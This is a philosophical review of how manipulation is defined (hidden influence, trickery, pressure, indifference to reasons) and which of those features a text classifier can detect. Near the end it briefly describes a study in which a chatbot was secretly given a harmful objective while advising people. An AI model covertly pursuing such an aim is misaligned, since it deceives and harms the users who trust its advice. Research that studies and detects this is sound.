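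Susser and colleagues don't consider a nudge such as a nutrition label manipulation, because it works in the open and helps people think. On their account, a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, because it exploits a bias they are unaware of, although the benefit might justify doing so. Some defenders of nudges reply that the cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that passengers on a crowded underground train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. Similarly, an influence that would be innocent if it were accidental can be manipulation when someone uses it on purpose.

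Hidden influence also helps explain why people worry about manipulation online. Companies can collect thousands of details about a person and adjust what that person sees in real time. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could tell when teenage users felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements at them, but did not deny that it could.

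Susser and colleagues' definition is less clear about whether the influence has to stay hidden. They call attempted covertness central to manipulation, but they also write that a manipulator has succeeded only if the target is unaware of the scheme. These statements are consistent if "manipulate", like "persuade", implies success. On that reading, someone who gets caught trying to influence you secretly has tried to manipulate you and failed.

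### Hidden intentions

On any reading, the definition of manipulation as hidden influence does not easily cover guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which people usually notice. One response is that the influence can be open as long as the intention behind it is hidden. The philosopher Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always pretend to have intentions other than their real ones. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, for example, Othello knows that Iago is advising him but mistakes him for a friend.

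Gregory Whitfield defends a similar view in *On the concept of political manipulation*, against those who doubt that manipulation is a single concept with a strict definition. On his account, manipulators try to get people to want or do something other than what they believe those people want. They use methods that obscure their intentions and let them deny those intentions later.

The view that manipulators hide their intentions fits Iago, but a teenager who nags for a new phone has an obvious intention, as do adolescents who press a friend to smoke. Whitfield requires only that manipulators could plausibly deny their intentions, but the teenager could hardly deny wanting the phone, and the nagging may still work.

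Belohrad has a better reply, which Cohen (2023) discusses in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* Belohrad asks whether a manipulator whom the target sees through could also be fully explicit about what they are doing. In one of Cohen's examples, a mother reminds her daughter how hard it was to raise her and asks how the daughter can do this to her, when "this" is a trivial decision about the daughter's own life. If the mother said, "I am trying to make you feel guilty so that you give in", the appeal probably wouldn't work.

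Cohen answers that describing an attempt to cause guilt is different from making one. The daughter already understands what her mother is doing, and gives in anyway. This seems right. A joke also stops working when it is explained, but that doesn't make jokes deceptive. Cohen's other example is weaker. Doctors sometimes give patients placebo pills and tell them so, and there is growing evidence that the pills still help. But few people would call it manipulation when a doctor explains a treatment and the patient accepts it.

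People also often hide their intentions without manipulating anyone. Cohen notes that a buyer doesn't manipulate a seller by keeping quiet about why they want the goods. The shop assistant with the undisclosed commission is a similar case. An annotator who treated every concealed motive as a sign of manipulation would flag much ordinary selling.

### The case against covertness

Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* gives the most detailed criticism of the view that manipulation is hidden influence. It begins with a problem that covertness appears to solve. Coercion takes away a person's choice, and manipulation also involves some control, since the manipulator steers the target towards a particular outcome. If the target can see this happening and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence. If they go along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Neither case seems to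 leave room for manipulation as a separate category, a problem Klenk calls the demarcation dilemma. Covertness offers a way out, because a target can go along willingly without knowing what is steering them.

Klenk nevertheless denies that manipulation must be covert, because some of it is open. In a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and repeatedly tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should. Janice cancels the trip. She may understand exactly what Mike is doing, and Klenk suggests that she would probably still cancel even if he admitted it.

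Someone might object that Mike does Janice no clear harm. Klenk therefore adds a case from another paper by Gorin, in which a recovering alcoholic competes with a colleague for a promotion. The colleague drinks in front of the recovering alcoholic, offers drinks and describes how pleasant it is to be drunk, without hiding the aim. After a stressful event, the recovering alcoholic starts drinking again, misses work and loses the promotion.

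Klenk's other three cases are less convincing. Zaire, an online marketing expert, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She had no plans for children, but she begins to have doubts, even though she knows how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money. Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter want to provoke her, but she gets angrier at the left anyway. Both women know the aim behind the influence, but they may not know how a particular advertisement or post is changing their feelings. The same may be true of the people in the co-writing experiments whose opinions shifted even after a warning. If "covert" can mean that the target doesn't know how the influence works, all of these influences may still be covert.

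The remaining case, which Klenk takes from Krstić and Saville, is Japanese propaganda in the Second World War. The propagandists used leaflets to promise good treatment to Black American soldiers who defected. They knew that these soldiers would not believe the promise, but hoped that white soldiers wouldn't realise this and would start to distrust the Black soldiers. The plan therefore depended on white soldiers not knowing what the Black soldiers thought, even if everyone could see that the leaflets were propaganda.

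Janice and the recovering alcoholic are better counterexamples because they can know who is influencing them, why, and through which feeling, so it is hard to call the influence covert in any sense.

Klenk also argues against the covertness account without relying on intuitions about cases. If manipulation must be hidden, an influence stops being manipulation when the target uncovers it. Suppose a car salesperson tries to sell you a more expensive model by asking you to imagine your colleagues' faces when they see you in it, and you realise this is an appeal to your pride. According to the covertness account, no manipulation has taken place. Klenk objects that manipulation should depend on what the salesperson does, not on whether you notice.

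This is less of a problem than it seems. Deception also depends on the target, since a liar whom nobody believes hasn't deceived anyone. We still blame the liar for trying, and "manipulate" could work the same way.

Klenk also argues that if targets can prevent manipulation by noticing it, they may seem to have a duty to do so, which would put part of the blame on the victim. Klenk adds that governments may prefer to educate the public when they should be restraining manipulators. But being able to prevent a wrong, such as fraud, doesn't make the victim responsible for it. Defining manipulation as hidden influence also leaves open who should act against it. Susser and colleagues, for example, want both to make people more aware of online influence and to deprive manipulators of the personal data they use.

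Klenk had earlier questioned another part of Susser and colleagues' account, the claim that manipulation is harmful mainly because it threatens autonomy, a person's capacity to understand and direct their own life. In *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), Klenk and Jeff Hancock reply that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. They argue that researchers have to test whether manipulative technology makes people less autonomous. If they are right, finding hidden influence in a message would not by itself show that the message had harmed anyone's autonomy.

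### Replies on behalf of covertness

Defenders of covertness could require only that the manipulator try to hide the influence. The salesperson would then be acting manipulatively even if you noticed. Susser and colleagues lean this way when they suggest that open guilt trips are usually attempts at hidden ones that failed. That may be true of many guilt trips, but it doesn't explain the cases of Mike, who can be completely open, or the colleague who is open about wanting a relapse.

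Defenders of the covertness account could also separate manipulative action from manipulated behaviour. A message might be manipulative because of how its author meant it to work, while a reader is manipulated only if it works on them unnoticed. Klenk is sympathetic, but points out that the account was supposed to be about what manipulators do. Still, the distinction is as useful for labelling text as the one between an attempt to persuade and its effect.

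A bolder reply is to deny that the open cases are manipulation. On this view, Janice's father coerced her if she couldn't resist his pressure, and otherwise she acted on a bad reason. Belohrad takes the first option for open influence in general, but Cohen argues that it has absurd results. Someone who cheated on their spouse after an open seduction could claim coercion and so escape blame. Drug companies often employ attractive sales representatives to influence doctors, who know why the representatives are there and prescribe more of the drugs anyway. Nobody would say that a pleasant conversation had coerced them. Openness normally gives people more control over how they respond, so it would be strange if it turned manipulation into coercion.

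The second option, that Janice acted on a bad reason, is harder to refute. It saves the definition by using "manipulation" more narrowly than usual. A researcher may choose to do that, but a detector built on that definition should ignore open guilt trips and nagging, which many users would expect it to find.

It may not be necessary to choose, because the demarcation dilemma assumes that people go along with an open influence either willingly or unwillingly, and there are degrees in between. Janice could still go to New York, but she would feel terrible about it. She is under more pressure than an argument would put on her and less than a robber would, so manipulation can be open and still fall between persuasion and coercion. Klenk's own solution is to define manipulation by the manipulator's indifference to reasons and to allow that coercion may sometimes be a form of it.

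### Non-rational influence

If manipulation can be open, perhaps it bypasses only the rational part of deliberation. The target still thinks about the decision, but the manipulator has introduced something that isn't a reason. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". If perverting a decision means adding non-rational influences to it, this account covers guilt trips and nagging and preserves the contrast with rational persuasion.

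Unfortunately, this account also covers much else. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may give smokers no new information, but it frightens some of them into quitting. A parent who asks a child to imagine being insulted is appealing more to feelings than to facts. People dress up for job interviews to make a good impression, although one smart outfit is little evidence of what they are usually like. Few people would call any of this manipulation. The account would also classify the cardiologist's smile in the drug leaflet as manipulation, along with most of the pleasant voices and catchy tunes in advertising.

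The table applies each definition to five cases.

| Case | No deliberation | Hidden influence | Hidden intention | Non-rational influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal message | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor's "10% do not survive" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open guilt trip | No | No | No | Yes |
| Nagging for a phone | No | No | No | Yes |
| Picture of a diseased lung | No | No | No | Yes |

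The last three rows are the same. No combination of these four tests can therefore separate the guilt trip from the smoking warning.

One way to defend the definition is to say that emotions can be rational. On this view, fear of lung cancer is a reasonable response to smoking, so a warning that evokes it counts as rational persuasion. But an annotator still has to decide which emotional appeals are rational, which is nearly the same as deciding which ones are manipulative.

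*Defining Manipulation* (2025) suggests that manipulation is influence that doesn't respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This definition can include open influence, and the paper presents it as one understanding among several, since manipulation comes in many varieties. But it runs into a similar difficulty, because whether an influence counts as manipulation depends on what "respect" requires. A health agency that prints the photograph may respect smokers' capacity to choose, or it may have given up on reasoning with them.

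### Reason used badly

The guilt trip and the warning seem to affect a person's thinking differently. Mike's remarks may lead Janice to give her parents' worry too much weight, while the photograph may help a smoker take a familiar risk seriously. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation by the damage it does to reasoning. Jason Hanna (2015) suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse.

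Gorin tests several versions of this idea and finds a counterexample to each. In one version, manipulators cause states of mind that prevent clear thought, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a security law. The doctor who says that 10% of patients do not survive is a counterexample, because he causes no such state and only exploits a weakness that his patient already has.

Perhaps, then, manipulators prevent people's reasoning from serving those people's own aims. That fits the doctor, whose patient wants any treatment that might extend her life. It doesn't fit a doctor who uses the same trick to help a severely depressed patient make the choice the patient thinks best. Gorin considers this second case manipulation too, but doesn't think it is wrong.

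He also describes James, who will inherit money from his cousin Jacques. Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to live. James shows him the strongest arguments against God's existence without interfering with his reasoning, and Jacques, after careful reflection, kills himself.

One could answer that Jacques's reasoning still failed, because it should have led him to what he really had reason to do, whatever he believed. Gorin responds with a case in which everything the target believes and does is well supported. Someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, they spend those months giving you sound arguments and sensible advice. Then they have to leave the country, and they never tell the lie. If you later read about the plan in their diary, you could reasonably say they had been manipulating you all along,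 although they had given you only good reasons.

If Gorin is right, a text can be manipulative without containing any false statements or bad arguments, though some readers will feel that this person was only preparing to manipulate you. The case also gives Belohrad some support, because the hidden plan behind the good advice makes it suspicious.

Gorin later proposed that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The would-be liar gives good advice because it builds trust, and would presumably have given bad advice if that had worked better. The advice happens to match your reasons but isn't guided by them. On this account, manipulation depends on how the influencer chooses what to say and no longer requires any damage to the target's thinking.

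Massimo Renzo (2025) keeps the focus on the target, arguing that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that people either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. On this view, manipulation uses a person's capacity to reason and act rather than bypassing it. The recovering alcoholic has strong reasons not to drink, which the rival wants to override. The second possibility covers helpful manipulation, as when the depressed patient makes the right choice because of how her doctor worded a percentage. The case of the would-be liar is harder to fit in, since you had good reasons to take the advice and probably took it for those reasons.

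Each of these accounts needs a standard for which reasons matter. Janice wants to see New York and thinks it is safe enough, so her own desires and beliefs give her a reason to go. If the city is more dangerous than she believes, she also has a reason to stay home that she doesn't know about. Even if the trip is good for her, it may distress her parents, which would give her a moral reason to reconsider. Mike thinks she ought to feel guilty, so from his point of view he is helping her notice a reason she has ignored. Whether he is manipulating her depends on whether he is right, or on whether his opinion is the standard.

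Two annotators could therefore agree on what Mike said, and agree that manipulation interferes with a person's response to reasons, yet label his words differently because only one of them thinks adult children owe their parents peace of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related risk. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call certain sales practices manipulative, and their critic Sarah Skwire suspects they do so because customers make choices that the two economists think irrational. She sees this as contempt for people who are poorer than the economists and may have reasons the economists don't share.

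## Manipulation as trickery, pressure or indifference to reasons

One way to settle which reasons count is to ask what the manipulator believes. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) bases its account of manipulation on this idea, and much of the later debate develops or disputes it. This account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, while its main rivals define it as pressure or as indifference to reasons. None of these accounts requires the influence to be hidden.

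### Moving the levers

Noggle starts with eight cases that seem to have little in common. In one, a swindler poses as a police officer and talks a woman into withdrawing her savings. In another, an adult sulks until a friend gives in. In a third, B. F. Skinner's students reportedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Only some of the cases involve lies, but Noggle argues that in all of them someone is trying to lead another person astray.

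He compares manipulators to people who adjust levers in someone else's mind. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has its ideal settings:

- **Beliefs** should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant. A charity can violate this ideal without lying if it doesn't mention that most donations go on overheads.
- **Desires** should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do. Satan violates this ideal when he reminds Christ, who is fasting, that he could turn stones into bread.
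- **Emotions** should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack brings up possible lay-offs at Jill's workplace so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him.

Manipulating someone means trying to move their beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ideally should be. Suppose Jack plays on Jill's worry about her job to influence her decision about the holidays. Jill may have good reason to worry, and Jack may say nothing false, but her job has nothing to do with that decision.

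The account can also separate a guilt trip from a picture of a diseased lung, which the tests based on hidden or non-rational influence could not do. A health agency that shows the picture because it thinks smokers worry too little is trying to move their fear towards its ideal setting. Noggle's own example is someone who describes starving children vividly so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight. He calls this "non-rational counselling". The same description would be manipulation if the speaker thought the children's suffering was irrelevant to the listener's decision.

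Other philosophers have proposed variations. Claudia Mills (1995) holds that manipulators knowingly offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. Noggle objects that this leaves out people who have stopped offering reasons, such as the adult who sulks. Anne Barnhill (2014) keeps the ideals but adds that falling short of them must typically be against the target's interests, or probably be so in the circumstances. A trick that reliably helps the people it is played on would not count as manipulation under her version.

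### Whose standards?

People often disagree about what is relevant, or about how angry or guilty someone should feel. Noggle considers using objective standards or the target's own, but settles on the influencer's. One reason is the parallel with lying. If you tell me something you believe is false, you have lied even if it turns out to be true. His other reason is that it makes little sense to forbid manipulation if people can't tell when they are doing it, and the one thing they can be sure of is what they themselves think is ideal for the other person. The abstract of *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* adds that the definition avoids long-running disputes about autonomy, freedom and practical rationality.

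A drawback of Noggle's account is that sincere people can't manipulate. A racist who stirs up fears that he shares isn't a manipulator, and neither is a child who sulks because she honestly thinks her wishes matter more than other people's. Noggle accepts both results, but says we can still criticise the racist for his racism, which may be worse than manipulation. When the philosopher Gillian Brock offered the sincere advertiser as a counterexample, Noggle replied that someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying either.

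Janice's father, Mike, thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty about her trip to New York, so by his own standards he is moving her guilt towards its ideal setting. On Noggle's account he therefore isn't manipulating her, although philosophers use the case as a standard example of a manipulative guilt trip.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Hanna and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein prefer an objective standard. They ask whether the belief, emotion or reason really is faulty. By that standard, Mike is a manipulator if his daughter's guilt is excessive. But taken at face value, the standard also makes a neighbour a manipulator for passing on a false rumour in good faith.

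Barnhill suspects that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently, which seems right. "He is manipulating her" is usually an accusation about someone's motives, so it makes sense to judge it by the influencer's standards. "She was manipulated" is more about what happened to the target, and it would be odd to take it back after learning that the influencer meant well.

### When nothing is faulty

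Some manipulation doesn't seem to involve a faulty state of mind by anyone's standards. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a terrible cook named Mark who tells his wife, Carola, that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. If he means it, Carola's belief that he is in danger is true, her fear is appropriate, and she has a good reason to eat.

Klenk's other example, adapted from Gorin, is a politician who finds that her voters care about the environment. She wins them over with sound arguments for protecting it, but she doesn't care about it herself. Noggle could answer that these voters falsely believe she shares their concern, and that this matters when they are choosing someone to act on it, but he has no such answer about Carola.

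Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) offers a broader account, in which all ordinary manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty belief or emotion, or it can be akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. Noggle argues that manipulative pressure works by causing akrasia. For example, a parent who is sure that a new phone would be bad for their child may say no forty-nine times and give in on the fiftieth. The parent's opinion of the phone hasn't changed, so the mistake is in the choice.

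This fits many cases of nagging, but people can also give in for good reasons. Carola may decide, after calm reflection, that keeping Mark safe is worth a bad lunch. She then acts on her better judgement, so the account implies that Mark hasn't manipulated her. Noggle could say that Mark coerced her instead, but the same problem comes up with milder pressure, as when a parent decides that a quiet week is worth the price of the phone.

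According to the encyclopedia, the claim about akrasia may also fail to convince. The dispute continues. *Manipulation: A Debate* (De Marco and Davies, 2026) introduces an exchange between Noggle and Shlomo Cohen, whose book on manipulation also appeared in 2025. Four other philosophers are due to respond in March 2027.

### Pressure

Carola's lunch suggests a simpler idea, that manipulation is pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) developed it in a book about informed consent. A doctor who wants a patient to take a necessary drug can give reasons or use coercion. But the doctor can also make it clear that a refusal would be upsetting, and the patient, still unconvinced, agrees in order to stay on good terms. The patient could have refused, but it would have been awkward and difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King count such in-between cases as manipulation.

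This is the same continuum of pressure as in Muir and colleagues' scale. Joel Feinberg's version has more steps, running from outright compulsion through coercion, manipulation, persuasion and enticement to simple requests. He treats requests as the mildest influence, but the people who used Muir and colleagues' scale disagreed widely about where to put them.

Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) argue that manipulation begins when influencers stop trying to convince someone in good faith and instead put calculated pressure on what they take to be the manipulable parts of that person's motivation. In their view, it becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

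The continuum easily explains why open guilt trips are manipulative, which the hidden-influence view struggles to do. But much pressure that falls well short of coercion isn't manipulative either. A library that fines people for late books, for example, pressures them without manipulating them. Kligman and Culver could reply that a fine doesn't exploit a weakness in anyone's motivation. In that case, however, an influence is manipulative because it exploits such a weakness, and the amount of pressure matters less.

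Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024) raises the related problem that innocent influences, such as dressing up for a job interview, also fall between persuasion and coercion. Writers define these two terms differently, so what falls between them varies too.

The continuum also leaves out manipulation that involves no pressure. A doctor who says that 10% of patients die, rather than that 90% survive, tells the truth and puts no pressure on the patient, so a scale of pressure would place him at the persuasion end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is not a problem for most of these writers, who claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

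### Either trickery or pressure

If some manipulation is trickery and some is pressure, a definition could include both. Joel Rudinow proposed something like this in 1978. Noggle (2021) retells his example in *Manipulation in Politics*. Smith has quarrelled with his wife and wants a psychiatric clinic to admit him for the night. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. Half an hour later, the police talk him down and bring him back, and the clinic admits him.

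Smith tricks the police into thinking he may kill himself, but not the officer, who heard the plan in advance but no longer has a workable way to refuse. Rudinow thinks Smith manipulates both the police and the officer. His first definition of manipulation covers deception, pressure and playing on a supposed weakness. He then drops pressure as a separate item because he thinks it is manipulative only when it targets a weakness that the influencer expects the person to be unable to resist.

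In 1996, Noggle suggested calling what happens to the officer "maneuvering", since Smith changes the officer's circumstances and leaves his mind alone. By 2021, Noggle was willing to call it situational manipulation, as opposed to psychological manipulation. Politics has many examples of situational manipulation, and some need no communication with the people affected. For example, a party can win by redrawing electoral districts in its own favour, without changing any voter's mind.

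Other writers combine trickery and pressure differently. Sapir Handelman places influences along three dimensions, pressure, deceit and control, so a lie told without any pressure has a distinct position. Patricia Greenspan thinks manipulation has "a foot in" both coercion and deception. If that means every case needs some of each, it is too strict, because teenagers can pressure a friend to smoke without misleading anyone.

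Critics usually complain that either-or definitions don't explain why trickery and pressure both count as manipulation. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) compares such definitions to laundry lists and adds two practical worries. A designer who tries to remove every item on the list may find that the remedies conflict, since making an influence transparent isn't always the best way to prevent harm. And if two kinds of manipulation have nothing in common, lawmakers can't assume that both deserve the same penalty.

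These are good reasons to keep looking for a common feature, but they don't show that there is one. "Manipulation" may just be one word for two things. That would be a bigger problem for philosophers than for an annotation scheme, which can easily use two labels.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk thinks the forms of manipulation share a feature that philosophers have missed because they ask what manipulators do instead of what they fail to do. On Klenk's definition, you act manipulatively if you use some method to get a person to do, think or feel something, and you disregard whether the method shows them any reasons they may have for it.

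The politician with the sound environmental arguments fits this definition well, since she uses arguments only because her voters respond to them and would have used slogans if those had worked better. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true, unlike liars, who want to keep you from the truth.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* turns the idea into a test. The influencer is persuading if they would have chosen a different method had theirs not revealed any reasons, and manipulating if they would have used it anyway. The test has to assume that the method would still have worked, because even the politician would drop arguments that stopped winning votes.

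An influencer can pass the test without being selfless or unemotional. A marketer whose poster describes the real benefits of a medicine can pass without caring about the lives of passers-by, because the poster shows them why they might want the medicine. Pictures and displays of feeling can also reveal reasons. The diseased lung on a cigarette packet isn't manipulation if the agency chose it to make smokers grasp the danger, but it is if the agency chose it only because it cut sales in a trial.

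Klenk first called this lack of concern "carelessness", but now calls his account the indifference view. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, explains that he dropped the earlier word because it made people think of someone lazy, when many manipulators are clever and plan every detail. Iago, for example, takes great care over Desdemona's handkerchief but is indifferent to whether it gives Othello a real reason to be jealous.

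Klenk has also changed what the influence must aim at. His earlier definition required an influencer with an intention, but many online influences have no obvious author. In an example from Cardiff University, a designer who only wants a good website runs an automated test that shows visitors two versions and keeps whichever sells more. The winning version may exploit people's habits although nobody meant it to. On Noggle's 1996 account, this is not manipulation, because nobody is trying to lead anyone astray.

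The indifference view now requires only that the influence have a function, a purpose that explains why it is there. When a subscription page makes it hard to cancel, the function is to keep customers. The function of YouTube's "watch next" system is to keep people watching, and it will recommend an extremist video if that works, whether or not the viewer has any reason to watch it. For Klenk, this is enough to make the system manipulative, whatever its designers intended. The view probably does not cover a writing assistant with an accidental slant, because changing opinions is not the slant's function.

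Manipulation may not require intention, though separating the two can seem strange. A survey of the field by Fleur Jongepier and Klenk quotes an imaginary apology by Marcia Baron in which someone is sorry for having manipulated a friend but says they didn't mean to and hadn't realised. The apology sounds odd, but less so from someone who has been sulking for a week, because people often sulk to get their way without having planned it. The example is a poor guide to automated influence because a website can't apologise.

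A more serious worry is that the indifference view covers too much. The candidate who wears a suit to an interview wants the job and picks the suit because it works. Parents get small children into their coats by whatever means are quickest. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children and says this is usually fine. He uses "manipulation" as a description, and thinks whether it is wrong depends on whether people in that situation owe each other reasons. This is consistent, but it brings the word closer to Buss's broad sense and further from what most people want a detector to find. Klenk himself says the view risks classing generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly.

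The view may also miss people who sincerely think they are giving reasons. Klenk counts Mike as a manipulator. But Mike may talk about being "sick with fear" because he thinks Janice has overlooked her duty to her parents. In that case, he does care about showing her a reason. The best evidence against him is that he repeats it all weekend. Janice needs to hear a reason only once or twice, so by Sunday he is probably just trying to wear her down.

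Baron also describes manipulativeness as a vice of character, in which a person goes too far in influencing others. The opposite vice is doing too little, such as failing to stop a drunk guest from driving home. But someone who keeps offering good arguments after being asked to stop also goes too far, and that person is a nuisance rather than a manipulator.

### Doing without a definition

Each of these accounts has counterexamples, and some philosophers conclude that no definition will work. Felicia Ackerman (1995) lists features people associate with manipulation, including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses. She argues that no single one is necessary or sufficient for an influence to be manipulative.

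Cohen's 2025 book develops this into a theory that calling something manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a machine. How well that metaphor fits depends on several features, such as whether the influencer gets into the target's head, exploits their vulnerabilities, isn't transparent, has effects the target doesn't want, or departs from what people expect in the situation. Cases range from clear manipulation to clear non-manipulation, with no sharp boundary. Cohen considers much manipulation harmless, as when someone tactfully soothes a nervous guest's insecurities, and denies that manipulation is typically bad.

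An account that allows exceptions to every rule is hard to refute with counterexamples, but it also gives less guidance. Two annotators could agree that a message is open, unwelcome and aimed at a weak spot, and still disagree about whether it is manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk's survey offers the defence that geologists study mountains even though nobody can say exactly how high a hill must be to become one. The comparison works for clear cases, but it is less reassuring for a classifier, which has to label every message as manipulation or not, including the borderline ones.

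Others are more pragmatic about definitions. Sunstein wants a legal right against manipulation and thinks an approximate definition of the forms worth regulating is enough. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem.

### Five tactics compared

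Irving's tactics from the encyclopedia show how far the accounts diverge. Suppose he wants Tonya to help him move house on Saturday, when she plans to visit her sister. He might try any of the following:

- **Charm:** he pays her sincere compliments until she wants to please him.
- **Exaggeration:** he plays up how quick and easy the move will be, although he expects it to take all day.
- **Guilt trip:** he says that she owes him this after all he has done for her. He believes it, but he is wrong.
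- **Nagging:** he asks every evening until she gives in, although she still thinks she should see her sister.
- **Gaslighting:** he insists that she has already promised and that her memory is failing, and knows that neither is true.

Tonya can see what he is doing when he charms, nags or tries to make her feel guilty. He chooses each tactic only because he expects it to work.

| Account | Question for the annotator | Charm | Exaggeration | Guilt trip | Nagging | Gaslighting |
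|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Is the target unaware of what is influencing them? | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Trickery, influencer's standards | Does the influencer think the belief, emotion or focus of attention is faulty? | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Trickery, objective standards | Is it really faulty? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistake | Does the target adopt something faulty or act against their better judgement? | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
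| Pressure | Does refusing have a cost that still leaves an acceptable alternative? | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Either-or | Is it trickery or pressure? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indifference | Would the influencer have used it even if it showed the target no reasons? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No definition | How closely does it resemble clear cases? | Slightly | Fairly closely | Closely | Fairly closely | Very closely |

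The either-or row uses an objective standard for trickery, and the last row is a matter of judgement. Rudinow's own version would also cover charm if Irving thought Tonya had a weakness for compliments.

Several answers depend on Irving's state of mind. If he knew that Tonya owed him nothing, the guilt trip would be trickery by his own standards too. If he complimented her only because he liked her, the compliment would not be manipulation even on the indifference view. In both cases, his words to her could be the same.

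## Which defining features a text can show

Irving could send Tonya the same words whether or not he was manipulating her. A detector usually has less information than readers of that example, so it matters which defining features appear in the text. Suppose a seller of walking holidays writes to a customer, "Only two places are left, and most people like you have booked." The message uses two of Cialdini's principles, scarcity and social proof, but which category it belongs to depends on facts outside the message.

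| Situation | Usual label | What the label depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims are true. The customer, a beginner, has asked how fast the trip is filling up and whether other beginners are going. | Rational persuasion | The booking records and her questions |
| Twelve places are left, and the seller knows it. | Deception, and manipulation on most accounts | The booking records and what the seller knew |
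| Both claims are true. The same trip runs again next month, but the seller leaves that out because this customer panics when she thinks she will miss something. | Manipulation on most accounts | The seller's reason for choosing these facts |
| Software sends the message to every beginner who views a trip with two places left. Both claims are accurate, and the company kept the wording because it sold more trips in a trial. | Disputed | Whether manipulation requires an intention |

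The seller who rushes the anxious customer says nothing false. *Decoding persuasion* (Bassi, Fomsgaard and Pereira-Fariña, 2024), a review of detection methods, adopts a scheme that calls such cases "rational manipulative persuasion". The category covers speakers who appeal to real facts but select them so that the audience can't properly assess the argument.

The automatic message is manipulation on the indifference account, but perhaps not on Noggle's 1996 account. The same is true of the website whose design came out of an automated test.

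### What it takes to see each feature

**Truth** is the easiest feature to check, but rarely from the message alone. Booking records show whether two places are left, but they may not show whether "most people like you" have booked, because the seller could mean beginners, people in their thirties or people who have looked at the page twice. Sometimes a falsehood becomes clear later in the conversation, for example if the seller offers places on the same trip to a group of six an hour later.

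Even a full set of records would not always show whether a message is deceptive. If the seller misread the booking system, the message is false but nobody is deceiving the customer. A true statement can also mislead. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) gives the example of a politician who says that "some people may have to pay higher taxes" under a plan that will raise everyone's taxes, and argues from it that checking for literal falsehoods is not enough.

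A **hidden aim** is by definition missing from the message. It may become clear later in the conversation, but an outsider usually needs other evidence, such as a commission agreement, to find it. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing the aim themselves. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) secretly gave a chatbot a harmful objective and then had 488 people ask it for advice. They knew what the chatbot's replies were meant to achieve, but someone who found the same replies online would have to guess.

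**Intention** is harder still to show, because even a complete record contains only evidence of it. A message from the seller to a colleague saying "She panics easily, so I told her it's nearly full" would be very good evidence. Within the conversation itself, the evidence might be that the seller brings up scarcity only after the customer says she needs time to think. In *ASSERT*, a Microsoft system for auditing chatbots, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) rejected defining deception as intentional falsehood because intent is "not identified from the transcript alone".

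The **target's weaknesses** often appear in a conversation, since people mention that they are anxious, lonely or short of money. But this doesn't show that anyone exploited those weaknesses. A seller may know that a customer panics easily and tell her that two places are left only because she asked. Companies may also learn about a weakness from browsing data, in which case the conversation wouldn't show it.

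**Freedom to refuse** leaves more traces in text than most of the other features. Threats are often explicit, because a threat only works if the target understands it. A longer conversation also shows whether the sender accepts a refusal or keeps asking. But the text may not show whether the target has an acceptable alternative. For example, "Book today or lose your deposit" is a mild threat if the deposit was £10 and a serious one if it was £2,000.

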